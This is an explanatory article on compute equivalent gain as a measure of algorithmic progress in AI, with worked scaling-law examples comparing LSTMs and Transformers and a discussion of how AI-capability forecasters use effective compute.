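# Measures of algorithmic progress in AI: compute equivalent gain, its alternatives, and how well each predicts capabilities

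## How compute equivalent gain works and why forecasters use it

Algorithmic progress in AI is improvement in the methods developers use to train models, including the network's design, the training procedure, and the selection of data. Better methods let developers train a better model with the same compute, or an equally good model with less. Compute equivalent gain (CEG) is the factor by which a new method cuts the training compute needed to reach a given performance, so a gain of 3 means the new method needs a third of the compute. Several of the best-known forecasts of AI capabilities since 2020 multiply such a gain by the growth in computing budgets, and the dates they produce depend heavily on how large the gain is and how steady it stays.

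### Training compute, loss and the scaling law

To train a language model, a developer runs a large body of text through it and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it predicts the text better. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). FLOP here is a total, not a rate per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that a single NVIDIA A100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at its rated speed. A training run of 10^24 FLOP would therefore take about 5,300 of these chips a week, and longer in practice because real clusters run below the rated speed.

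The usual score for a language model is its loss, which measures how poorly it predicts text. At each position in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so lower is better. A loss of 2.5 corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about one in twelve. No model can reach zero, because most sentences could continue in more than one way, and the lowest achievable loss is called the irreducible loss.

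The rest falls in a regular way as compute grows. A scaling law is a fitted formula for that fall, and the simplest version is

L = E + A·C^(−α)

where L is the loss, C the training compute, E the irreducible loss, A a constant that sets the height of the curve, and α the scaling exponent, which sets how steeply loss falls with compute. The formula presumes that the developer splits each budget sensibly between a larger model and more text.

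*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses an irreducible loss E of 1.9 and reports a measured exponent α of 0.093. We can combine these with A = 100 for a numerical example. Because A is just a round number and the paper's experiments were far smaller than 10^24 FLOP, the results illustrate the formula and don't describe a real model. At 10^23 FLOP, the reducible part of the loss is 0.73 and the total is 2.63. Ten times the compute multiplies the reducible part by 10^(−0.093), or 0.81, which lowers the total to 2.49. Another factor of ten lowers it to 2.37. Halving the reducible part takes about 1,700 times the compute, but this factor depends heavily on the exponent. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), with different data and a different tokenizer, obtained an exponent of 0.154, which reduces the factor to about 90.

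### The gain as a shift of the curve

Suppose someone finds a method with a gain of 3. On a plot of loss against compute, with compute on a logarithmic scale, the new method's curve has the same shape as the old one but is shifted left by a factor of three. In the formula, 3C replaces C.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss, old method | Loss, new method (gain of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 2.63 | 2.56 |
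| 10^24 | 2.49 | 2.43 |
| 3 × 10^24 | 2.43 | 2.38 |
| 10^25 | 2.37 | 2.33 |

The new method at 10^24 FLOP matches the old one at 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so researchers say the new run has an effective compute of 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Effective compute is actual training compute multiplied by the gain over a reference method, here the old one. A developer could also use the new method to reach the old loss of 2.49 with less compute, about 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP.

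The table also shows that a threefold gain can correspond to a small difference in loss. The two methods' losses differ by 0.06 at 10^24 FLOP, and the shift is equivalent to lowering A from 100 to about 90. Because the curve is so flat, a 1% error in the reducible loss changes the estimated gain by about 11%. Any conversion of performance into compute magnifies small differences in this way, whether they come from real improvements or measurement errors.

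### Where the measure came from

Computer scientists have long judged an algorithm for a fixed task, such as sorting a list, by the number of operations it takes. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, applied this idea to machine learning by measuring the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. They preferred this to comparing benchmark scores because equal gains in score are not always equal achievements. Raising accuracy from 94.99% to 99.99%, for example, is a much greater achievement than raising it from 89% to 94%.

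They measured how much compute later networks needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the wave of interest in neural networks. The target was 79.1% "top-5" accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, where an answer counts as correct if the right label is among the model's five best guesses. They trained most of the networks from public code, and calculated each network's compute by multiplying the operations per image by the number of images it took to reach the target. The compute needed fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months. EfficientNet-b0, the most efficient of the networks, needed 22 times fewer passes through the data than AlexNet and half the operations per pass. Moore's law, the historical rate of improvement in computer chips, would have given an 11-fold improvement over the same period.

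Hernandez and Brown acknowledged that the 44-fold gain depended heavily on details of training. AlexNet was originally trained for 90 passes through the data, and the last 28 raised its accuracy only from 78.8% to 79.1%. If training had stopped after 62 passes, the measured gain would have been 30-fold. Lowering the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) more smoothly often raised the newer networks' measured efficiency by a factor of two to four, without meaningfully changing their final accuracy.

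The same paper defined effective compute in roughly its present sense. It compared actual progress with that of an imaginary developer who scales up the models of 2012 with more compute, parameters and data, plus some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that". From 2012 to 2018, the compute in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold and efficiency, by the AlexNet measure, grew 25-fold. Multiplying the two gives a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute. Hernandez and Brown called this part speculative and thought 25 was probably too low, because the method cannot measure the progress that first makes a capability possible. Nobody had scaled up the systems of 2011 until they matched AlexNet, so the estimate leaves out AlexNet's own contribution to efficiency.

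Davidson, Denain and colleagues later introduced the name in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). They wanted to compare techniques that raise performance after the main training run, but the inventors of each technique had tested it on a different benchmark. For each technique, they compare two models trained with the same compute C, one with the technique applied and one without. They then estimate the compute C′ that a model without the technique would need to match the better performance. The compute equivalent gain is C′/C. Most of the techniques they surveyed had a gain above 5. They added that the result is relative to a family of models, and that they did not know how gains change with training compute or how much several techniques together would gain.

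Both sets of figures are now dated. The 44-fold fall describes image classifiers of the 2010s, and Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* later estimated that progress on the same benchmark was equivalent to doubling compute every nine months. The 2023 gains come from language models of the GPT-3 and GPT-4 generation. Forecasters still use the method, but with newer numbers.

### The forecasting recipe

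A forecast built on effective compute multiplies the growth rate of training compute by the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency. Heim and Koessler put the growth of training compute at about fourfold a year since 2010. For efficiency, forecasters commonly use an estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends. They estimate that the compute needed for a given language-modelling performance halves every eight months, which is an efficiency gain of 2.8 times a year. Together, the two rates give growth in effective compute of about elevenfold a year. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* uses a similar round figure of tenfold a year.

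The forecaster then needs a function that converts effective compute into something people care about. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, give its general form as Y = F(A·C). Here A is the efficiency multiplier, not the scaling-law constant, C is compute, and Y is the time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled human if a model completes it half the time. The growth rate of Y is the sum of the growth rates of compute and efficiency, multiplied by a factor for how strongly the time horizon responds to compute. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, instead maps effective compute to a capability index, a single score fitted from many benchmarks. In its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), each tenfold increase in effective compute adds a constant number of index points, and the index currently rises by 15 points a year.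 If effective compute grows tenfold a year, fourfold growth in training compute accounts for about 9 of those points and better methods for the other 6.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) traces the history of this way of forecasting. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report estimated the compute needed to train something like a human brain, converted expected algorithmic progress into extra compute, and arrived at a median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence. Tom Davidson's later takeoff model added the effect of AI on AI research and gave a median of 2040. Compute and algorithms then both improved faster than Davidson had assumed. Updating only these growth rates in his model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s, about a decade earlier.

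Forecasters use compute equivalent gain because it expresses the effects of a new optimiser, a better architecture and a larger data centre in the same unit. On a logarithmic scale these effects add up, and a forecaster can change the assumption about budgets without changing the one about methods. Effective compute also has no upper limit, whereas benchmarks saturate. Models reached human level on GLUE, a popular language test, nine months after its release. Heim and Koessler note that some AI companies also use effective compute to decide when during training to run the tests that their safety policies require.

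However, analysts seldom measure the efficiency term directly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares it to the Solow residual, the part of economic growth that economists cannot trace to additional labour or capital and so attribute to productivity. Analysts estimate the efficiency gain in the same way, by subtracting the expected contribution of compute from the total improvement and attributing the rest to algorithms. Any error in their estimate of compute's contribution therefore becomes an error in the gain.

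### Four assumptions behind the recipe

Multiplying compute by the gain gives a sound forecast only if the gain is the same at every training scale, gains from separate innovations multiply together, one performance metric represents general capability, and methods improve with time and not with compute. These assumptions are convenient, but there is evidence against each of them.

Giving the gain as a single number assumes that the old and new curves are parallel. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) makes this assumption explicitly, modeling capability as a straight line in the logarithm of training compute and treating all algorithmic progress as a change in the line's height. It notes that progress may change the slope instead, which would make the saving vary with the level of compute. Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer, the design behind modern language models,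 was 7.9 times as efficient as its predecessor, the LSTM, at a lenient loss threshold and 29 times as efficient at a stricter one, which takes more compute to reach. How much this matters depends on the reference method. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that AI companies measure their progress every few months against recent methods, and that the distortion in their figures is therefore small. That reasoning does not apply to a forecaster who uses a gain accumulated over a decade.

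Multiplying the gains from individual changes can overstate their combined effect, even in small experiments. When Gundlach and colleagues tested a set of changes one at a time, the product of the individual gains was 21.7, but the changes together yielded a gain of 7.9. Overlap could explain the gap, since two changes that fix the same weakness cannot both save the full amount of compute. Hernandez and Brown had already warned that gains may combine in ways that are hard to predict. Forecasts that combine the gains expected from individual innovations are open to this error, which forecasters can avoid by starting from one overall rate of progress.

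Effective compute is defined only relative to a chosen performance metric. Heim and Koessler note that loss is easy to measure and changes smoothly with compute, but may be a poor guide to what a model can do in the world. Benchmarks are closer to practical use, but they are harder to measure and their scores can jump. The gain also depends on the metric. Davidson and colleagues found that InstructGPT's training on human feedback produced a compute equivalent gain of more than 3,900 for following instructions, but no gain on many standard language tests. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation that uses effective compute, raises another problem. Progress may be faster at reducing the compute needed for existing capabilities than at producing new ones, and a single multiplier treats the two alike. *GATE* still keeps the concept as a useful abstraction. The AI Futures Project also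 still uses it, but now calls the idea that one compute number determines capability "increasingly fraught" and displays the capability index by default.

Any rate quoted per year treats progress as a function of time. In an Epoch AI newsletter essay, a researcher behind one such estimate admits to having modelled software quality as growing exponentially with time alone. But compute was growing too. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that the training compute of notable models rose 4.1-fold a year, which makes it hard to separate the effect of time from the effect of compute. Compute could drive the gain in two ways. Larger runs may bring out the advantage of methods that researchers already have, or researchers may need more compute for the experiments through which they find new ones. Whitfill and colleagues base their forecast on the need for experiments. They assume that compute,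 not research labour, limits the search for better methods, so halving compute growth would halve growth in the time horizon. They call this assumption contestable.

However, the Epoch AI essay points to a recent year in which capabilities improved without much growth in training compute, and suggests that better data is the more likely cause. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* adds that developers may have found methods that favour large scale because they were scaling up. If budgets stopped growing, developers might look for other kinds of methods, in which case past experience would be a poor guide to what they would find.

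### What to ask of a rival measure

Forecasters can use a measure only if someone can observe it, and compute equivalent gain is hard to observe. To confirm a gain of 3 at 10^24 FLOP, a laboratory would have to use 3 × 10^24 FLOP on a method it has already abandoned. No one will fund that test for a gain in the thousands, so analysts extrapolate the old method's scaling curve instead. Outsiders often do not know the new model's training compute either. Heim and Koessler concluded that effective compute was better suited to internal use by companies than to use by regulators. An alternative measure would have an advantage if it relied on public records or on an experiment cheap enough for others to repeat.

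The measure should also be stable, meaning that competent analysts who make different but reasonable choices get similar numbers. The AlexNet result fell from 44 to 30 with a different choice of when to stop training the old network. The spread is much wider for language models. The Epoch AI essay collects estimates of software progress in pre-training, and their error bars run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year.

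Finally, the measure has to hold when compute growth changes, since that is when forecasters need it most. Suppose growth in training compute drops from fourfold to twofold a year. If methods keep improving 2.8-fold a year, effective compute grows 5.7-fold a year, or about 5,800-fold over five years. If progress in methods slows in proportion to compute growth, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, effective compute grows 3.4-fold a year, or about 430-fold over five years. The two assumptions gave the same forecast as long as compute grew fourfold every year.

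## When the gain depends on scale: exponents and CEG functions

Some of the most important changes in language modelling save a modest factor of compute in a small experiment and a very large factor in a frontier training run. Gundlach and colleagues therefore replace the single number for compute equivalent gain (CEG) with a function of compute, which they call the CEG function.

### From a number to a function

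The CEG function f gives the gain from replacing an old training method with a new one at each compute budget C. A developer who uses the new method with compute C/f(C) gets the same performance as one who uses the old method with C. If f(10^20) is 50, a developer can match a model that took 10^20 FLOP with the old method by using 2 × 10^18 FLOP with the new one. "Method" covers everything except the compute itself, including the network's design, the optimiser and how the developer divides the budget between model size and data.

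The single figure usually quoted, which Gundlach and colleagues call a CEG multiplier, is the value of f at one chosen budget. If the function is flat, the multiplier is the same at every budget, so quoting it alone loses no information. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that one test at any scale is then enough to find it, whereas a gain that varies with compute requires tests at many scales. The function can also have gaps. If the old method stops improving at some loss, no amount of compute will let it match a new method that goes below that loss, and the gain there is undefined or, informally, infinite.

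### Parallel curves and tilted curves

In the scaling law L = E + A·C^(−α), a new method can change the coefficient A, the exponent α, or both. The difference is easiest to see on a log-log plot of the reducible loss, L − E, against compute, where the law is a straight line.

A new coefficient moves the line without tilting it. The horizontal distance between the old and new lines is the same everywhere, so the gain is constant at (A1/A2)^(1/α), where A1 is the old coefficient and A2 the new one. A new exponent tilts the line. If the new line is steeper, the distance between the two widens as budgets grow, and the gain grows as a power of compute. *Bending the Scaling Law Curve in Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2026), which concerns the models that choose what to show users of online services, gives the example of a new method that doubles the exponent. The compute that the old method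 needs to match it then grows as the square of the new method's compute.

The same contrast applies to the line that *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* fits between capability and the logarithm of compute. Progress that raises the line adds the same number of points at any compute budget, while progress that steepens it adds more points at larger budgets.

Most improvements appear to be parallel. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) calls improvements to the constant more common than improvements to the exponent. It names two exceptions, the move from LSTMs to Transformers and the mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only part of the network. Optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training, are a typical parallel case. In one set of experiments that *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling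 Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reviews, the exponents stayed between 0.049 and 0.051 for every optimiser, and the faster ones only lowered the line.

### Deriving the gain

Suppose the old method has coefficient A1 and exponent α1, the new one has A2 and α2, and both have the same irreducible loss E. Sharing E is a reasonable assumption if both methods learn from the same text. E then cancels, and the old method with compute C matches the new method with compute C′ when

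A1·C^(−α1) = A2·C′^(−α2)

The gain is the ratio C/C′. An analyst can express it in terms of either budget, and the two expressions differ.

To express it in terms of the old method's budget, solve the equation for C′. This gives C′ = (A2/A1)^(1/α2)·C^(α1/α2). Dividing C by this gives

f(C) = (A1/A2)^(1/α2)·C^(1−α1/α2)

This is the old-budget gain, or how many times less compute a developer who trained a model the old way would have needed with the new method.

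To express it in terms of the new method's budget, solve for C instead and divide by C′:

g(C′) = (A1/A2)^(1/α1)·C′^(α2/α1−1)

The new-budget gain is how many times more compute the old method would have needed to match a model already trained with the new method.

When the exponents are equal, the powers of compute cancel and both formulas reduce to the constant (A1/A2)^(1/α). When they differ, the formulas still agree about any matched pair of models, since both give the ratio of the same two budgets. But entering the same number of FLOP, X, into both formulas compares different pairs of models. The old-budget gain f and the new-budget gain g are then related by f(X) = g(X)^(α1/α2). If the new exponent is larger, the old-budget gain is smaller whenever the gains exceed 1, and the gap widens as they grow.

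### A worked example: from LSTM to Transformer

An LSTM reads text one token at a time and keeps a fixed-size memory of what it has read. A Transformer can look back directly at the earlier tokens in its window. Gundlach and colleagues fitted a scaling law to small training runs of each. They report A = 39.7 and α = 0.067 for the LSTM, and A = 74.9 and α = 0.089 for a "historical" Transformer, built roughly as in 2017. The Transformer therefore has the worse coefficient but the better exponent.

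With these values, the old-budget gain is about 0.0008·C^0.247 and the new-budget gain is about 0.000077·C′^0.328. A tenfold larger budget multiplies the old-budget gain by 1.8 and the new-budget gain by 2.1.

| Budget in the formula (FLOP) | Old-budget gain (the LSTM has this budget) | New-budget gain (the Transformer has this budget) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 7.2 | 13.8 |
| 10^19 | 40 | 130 |
| 1.3 × 10^22 | 230 | 1,400 |

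The budget in the bottom row, 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, is the one Gundlach and colleagues use for notable models in 2023. According to the two fitted curves, an LSTM with that budget would reach a loss of about 3.2, and a Transformer would need only 5.6 × 10^19 FLOP to match it, 230 times less. A Transformer with the same budget would reach a loss of about 2.7, and an LSTM would need 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP to match it, 1,400 times more.

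Gundlach and colleagues estimate that language models at this budget were 3,360 times as efficient as LSTMs, and attribute a factor of 1,309 to innovations whose gain depends on scale. That factor includes the best split of compute between model size and data, which the Transformer fit above also assumes. The 1,309 is close to the 1,400 in the table and far from the 230, so it must be a new-budget gain, even though the paper formally defines the CEG function from the old method's budget. Rounding can explain the remaining difference, because the published exponents have only three decimal places and the missing digits could put the calculated gain anywhere from about 600 to 3,200. That range leaves out the uncertainty from extrapolating fits made on far smaller runs.

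A quoted gain therefore needs to come with the scale and the method whose budget is fixed. The Transformer's advantage could be 14-fold or 1,400-fold depending on the scale, and two analysts with identical data can differ sixfold if they fix different methods' budgets. For small gains, the choice of method hardly matters. With these exponents, a gain of 1.5 with the new method's budget fixed corresponds to a gain of 1.36 with the old method's budget fixed at the same number of FLOP.

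Extrapolated to smaller budgets, the fitted lines cross at about 3 × 10^12 FLOP, below which the LSTM would be the better choice. The crossing is well outside the range of the fits, so its exact position is unreliable. But Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) also warn in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* that older designs such as the LSTM can be more efficient than the Transformer at small scale. A laboratory that screens ideas in small experiments could reject a method that would have worked well in a large run. Gundlach and colleagues consider this a real possibility, and infer that limiting compute would make such methods harder to discover as well as less useful.

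### Dividing a budget between model size and data

A gain can also depend on scale in a more complicated way. The clearest example is a change in how compute is divided between model size and training data, with no change in architecture. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so C ≈ 6ND, where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens. If compute is fixed, a larger model must train on fewer tokens.

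*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) recommended using most of any increase in compute (C) to enlarge the model, with model size (N) growing as C^0.73 and training data (D) as C^0.27. With ten times the compute, a developer would train a model 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times as much text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) drew on more than 400 training runs and concluded that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for the same tenfold increase. It attributed part of the disagreement to Kaplan et al.'s use of the same learning-rate schedule for every run, which made training on less text look worse than it was.

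To test their rule, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This used the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tasks. On MMLU, a test of knowledge across many subjects, it scored 67.5%, more than 7 points higher than Gopher.

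Gundlach and colleagues work out how much compute the new rule saves. They take as the truth the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to their runs:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The term with N is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the term with D is the loss due to limited data. They then imagine a developer who follows Kaplan's rule, which in their units is N = 3.6 × 10^(−6)·C^0.73 and D = 4.6 × 10^4·C^0.27. Putting these into the formula gives the loss this developer reaches with compute C. Next they calculate how little compute would reach the same loss with the best possible split. The ratio of the two budgets is the gain:

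M(C) = 1.85 × 10^(−20)·C·(28,737.9/C^0.2482 + 20.337/C^0.0756)^6.512

The expression in brackets is the reducible loss under Kaplan's rule. Its two terms shrink at different rates, so M is not a simple power of compute and can't be described by a change of exponent. The table gives M at four budgets, along with the model sizes the two rules imply.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters, Kaplan's rule | Parameters, best split | Gain M |
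|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 1.7 million | 10 million | 2.6 |
| 6 × 10^18 | 180 million | 180 million | 1.0 |
| 1.3 × 10^22 | 50 billion | 5.8 billion | 3.7 |
| 10^23 | 220 billion | 15 billion | 7.3 |

At 10^16 FLOP, Kaplan's rule produces a model that is too small. Near 6 × 10^18 FLOP, the two rules coincide, so switching between them gains nothing. Above that, Kaplan's rule produces a model that is too large and trained on too little text, and it wastes more compute as the budget grows.

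M approaches a power law, with an exponent of 0.508, only at very large budgets, where the shortage of data dominates. Gundlach and colleagues offer this power law as an approximation from roughly 10^23 FLOP, but at that budget it gives a gain of 3, less than half the value from the full formula. The approximation leaves out the model-size term, which still makes up 13% of the bracket, and raising the bracket to a power of 6.5 magnifies the resulting error.

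M is an old-budget gain because C is the budget of the developer who follows Kaplan's rule. A developer following Kaplan's rule would need about 7 times as much compute, not 3.7, to match one who spends 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP with the best split. Gundlach and colleagues divide their factor of 1,309 into 352 for the move from LSTMs to Transformers under Kaplan's rule and 3.7 for the better split. Using 7 instead of 3.7 would leave the total unchanged but attribute more of it to the split and less to the Transformer.

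It is also uncertain how closely developers followed Kaplan's rule, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that the recipe behind many models is unknown. Ho and colleagues separately calculated that the Chinchilla rule saved 1.75-fold for models on the scale of GPT-2 and 4-fold on the scale of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. PaLM had 1.44 training tokens per parameter, which implies about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. At that budget M is about 26. The discrepancy arises largely because Kaplan's rule, as Gundlach and colleagues write it, would have called for 2.3 trillion parameters and only 180 billion tokens, a far more lopsided design than the one Google chose. Applying Hoffmann's formula to PaLM's actual size and data gives a saving of 3.6, close to the figure from Ho and colleagues. The gain over what developers actually did was therefore probably much smaller at the largest scales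 than M implies.

### The same models measured from two starting points

If gains depend on scale, the measured speed of progress depends on the reference method. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of modern mixture-of-experts Transformers that all use the same method, with more training compute for each successive model. Their gain over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while their gain over dense Transformers, in which every token passes through the whole network, stays at 2.

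The formula for the new-budget gain explains the 63%. If compute grows by some factor each year, the gain grows by that factor raised to the power α2/α1 − 1. This power is 0.328 for the LSTM and the historical Transformer, so if compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the gain grows by a factor of 4.1^0.328 = 1.59, or 59% a year. The modern Transformer's slightly higher exponent of 0.093 would give 73%. If the reference has the same exponent, the power is zero and the gain stays constant however fast compute grows.

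The 0% figure assumes that mixture-of-experts designs reduce compute by the same factor at every scale. Forethought disputes this, citing two studies in which these designs' advantage over dense Transformers is well above a factor of 2 and increases with compute. If those studies are right, progress measured against dense Transformers would also appear positive. It would still differ from progress measured against LSTMs, so the result would depend on the reference method.

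Effective compute is still consistent as long as the reference architecture stays the same. A Transformer with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP has an effective compute of 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP in LSTM terms, and putting that figure into the LSTM's scaling law gives the Transformer's loss. If compute rises tenfold, the Transformer's effective compute in LSTM terms rises 21-fold. A forecaster who puts that 21-fold increase into a scaling law fitted to Transformers mixes references and counts the better exponent twice, predicting that the reducible loss will fall by 24% instead of the correct 19%.

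A more common mistake is to read a historical rate of progress as a rate of invention. In the mixture-of-experts example, nobody invents anything after the first model, yet efficiency relative to LSTMs keeps growing exponentially. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that even certain future progress relative to a fixed old method would not guarantee any progress relative to current models. Ho and colleagues' trend implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023, but they did not observe a gain of even 10,000-fold anywhere in their data, and they caution that the extrapolation ignores how gains vary with scale. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10^16 FLOP, roughly a decade of new methods yielded only about a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law would have delivered in ten years.

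### The parallel in classical computer science

Computer scientists have long classified algorithms by their order, which describes how the number of steps grows with the problem size n, ignoring constant factors. An algorithm of order n² takes four times as many steps when the problem doubles in size, whatever its constant factor. Halving the steps at every size improves the constant, much like a parallel shift in a scaling law. Improving the order is more like improving the exponent, because the gain grows with the size of the problem and eventually outweighs any constant factor.

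In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) measured such improvements across 113 families of algorithms, each solving one problem. Going from order n to order log n makes an algorithm 2 times faster at n = 4 and 4 times faster at n = 16. For nearest-neighbour search, which finds the stored item most similar to a given one, the improvement is 15-fold at n = 100 and about 4 million-fold at n = 100 million.

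The annual rate of progress also depends on problem size, even though the discoveries and their dates are the same. The median algorithm family improved by 6% a year for problems of size one thousand, 15% for one million and 28% for one billion. Algorithms improved faster than computer hardware in 18% of families for problems of size one thousand and in 43% for one billion. A rate of algorithmic improvement is therefore defined only for a given problem size n, just as the gain from the Transformer is defined only for a given amount of compute.

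The analogy is weaker for constants. Some algorithms of excellent order are useless in practice because their constants are enormous. Sherry and Thompson give the example of the Coppersmith–Winograd method for multiplying matrices, which, to their knowledge, no one has ever implemented. They found such cases to be rare. In the 65% of algorithm families where they could count the actual steps of the first and last algorithms, including the constants barely changed the measured improvement. In scaling laws, however, the coefficients are essential. Dropping them from the LSTM–Transformer calculation and keeping only the power of compute would change the new-budget gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP from 1,400 to 18 million.

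A mathematician can prove an algorithm's order for problems of any size, but no comparable proof exists for the exponent of a Transformer or an LSTM. Researchers estimate the exponent from the runs they can carry out and assume that the line stays straight at larger scales. Hoffmann and colleagues saw slight curvature even within the range they tested.

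## Which innovations change the exponent: the experimental evidence

To find out whether an innovation changes the exponent, researchers have to train models with and without it at several sizes and compare the slopes. Many studies do this for new methods, but few go back to methods as old as the LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues did so in three days on eight GPUs. The claim that most algorithmic progress depends on scale rests largely on their results.

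### Replacing one component at a time

The experiments started with a "modern" Transformer of 3.6 million parameters and replaced one component at a time with an older or alternative version. They then compared how much compute each model needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach. At that loss, a model gives the right token a probability of about one in 200, so these were very weak models.

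| Component | Purpose | Change | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range | From after each layer to before it | 1.87 |
| Optimiser | Adjusts the parameters during training | From SGD to AdamW | 1.67 |
| Position encoding | Marks where each token stands in the text | From sinusoidal to rotary | 1.44 |
| Activation function | Lets the network represent curved relationships | From GeLU to SwiGLU | 1.17 |
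| Learning-rate schedule | Sets how large the adjustments are at each stage | Among three common schedules | Under 1.05 |

All of these gains are below 2. Gundlach and colleagues also found that papers that introduce an innovation tend to report larger gains from it than later papers that include it only for comparison.

They then produced the "historical" Transformer by replacing four of the components at once, all except the optimiser. The four individual gains multiply to 3.55, but the measured combined gain was 1.33. It fell short by a factor of about 2.7, as did the gain in the comparison with the LSTM (7.9 measured, against a product of 21.7). They suggest an analogy with a modern car that has a Model T engine, which might run worse than the original Model T because nothing else in the car suits the engine. Taking one component out of a modern design may likewise reduce performance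 by more than the component itself contributes.

The size of the shortfall is uncertain, because the figure of 1.33 comes from curves fitted to many runs, while individual training curves give 2.7, which is much closer to 3.55. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) added components to an older design instead of removing them from a newer one. In a model of about 50 million parameters, layer normalisation, rotary encoding and FlashAttention (a faster way to compute the Transformer's attention step on a chip) had gains of 1.84, 1.87 and 1.06. The product of these gains is 3.65, and the measured gain from all three together was 3.48. In a model about twice the size, the product was 1.92 and the measured gain 1.80. This fits the car analogy, since adding a new part to an old design does not leave the rest of the system mismatched in the same way. Multiplying gains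 may therefore be fairly safe when researchers measured each one by adding the component, and much less safe when they measured it by removing the component.

### The slopes of Transformers and LSTMs

For the scaling experiments, Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million. They trained every model on C4, a filtered collection of web pages, using 40 tokens per parameter. The best learning rate varies with architecture and size, so for each architecture they tried eight rates at each of 11 widths in short runs, then fitted a rule to set the rate for the sizes in between.

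These runs produced exponents of 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the historical Transformer and 0.093 for the modern one. The refinements made after 2017 barely changed the exponent. Even if the difference of 0.004 is real, it would increase the modern Transformer's advantage over the historical one only about 1.7-fold as compute grows by five orders of magnitude. The move from LSTM to Transformer changed the exponent by more than five times as much.

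The main doubt is whether the LSTMs were as well tuned as the Transformers. Gundlach and colleagues based them on a strong recipe from 2017 and checked that two layers did worse than one at every size. But the recipe also used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training to prevent overfitting. Turning dropout off lowered the loss of a small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. According to the LSTM scaling law, the same improvement would otherwise take about eight times the compute. Changing other settings may help as much, and Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs.

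Researchers long thought that the simple optimiser SGD was inherently bad for Transformers, until Srećković and colleagues (2025) nearly closed its gap with Adam by using small batches and high momentum. A better setting for LSTMs could be found in the same way, but it would cast doubt on the main result only if it helped large LSTMs more than small ones. An equal improvement at every size would change the coefficient but not the exponent. One candidate is how far back the training signal reaches, which was only 32 tokens in these LSTMs and might have held back the larger ones more.

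The exponents are also meaningful only within one experimental setup. Porian and colleagues (2024), whose training setup Gundlach and colleagues partly followed, obtained exponents from 0.092 to 0.106 for Transformers alone. That spread is more than half the gap between the Transformer and LSTM exponents, so a forecaster cannot compare a Transformer exponent from one paper with an LSTM exponent from another.

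### Extrapolating to the frontier

Extending these fits to the compute of notable 2023 models gives the 3,360-fold gain over LSTMs. The two scale-dependent changes, the Transformer and the better split of compute, account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. The other changes contribute a factor of about 2.6, including a factor of 2 that Gundlach and colleagues assign to mixture-of-experts designs. The full 3,360-fold gain is about a sixth of the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues inferred from released models. Better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens and many small innovations could account for the difference.

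These totals have changed since the paper's first version in November 2025, which gave 6,930 for 2023 and 21,400 for 2025. The revision halved the 2023 total, which gives some idea of how sensitive the calculation is. Forethought still quoted the 21,400 figure in August 2026, comparing it with a gain of only 155 if compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP. The larger gain implies a doubling about every seven months, and the smaller one about every 13 months.

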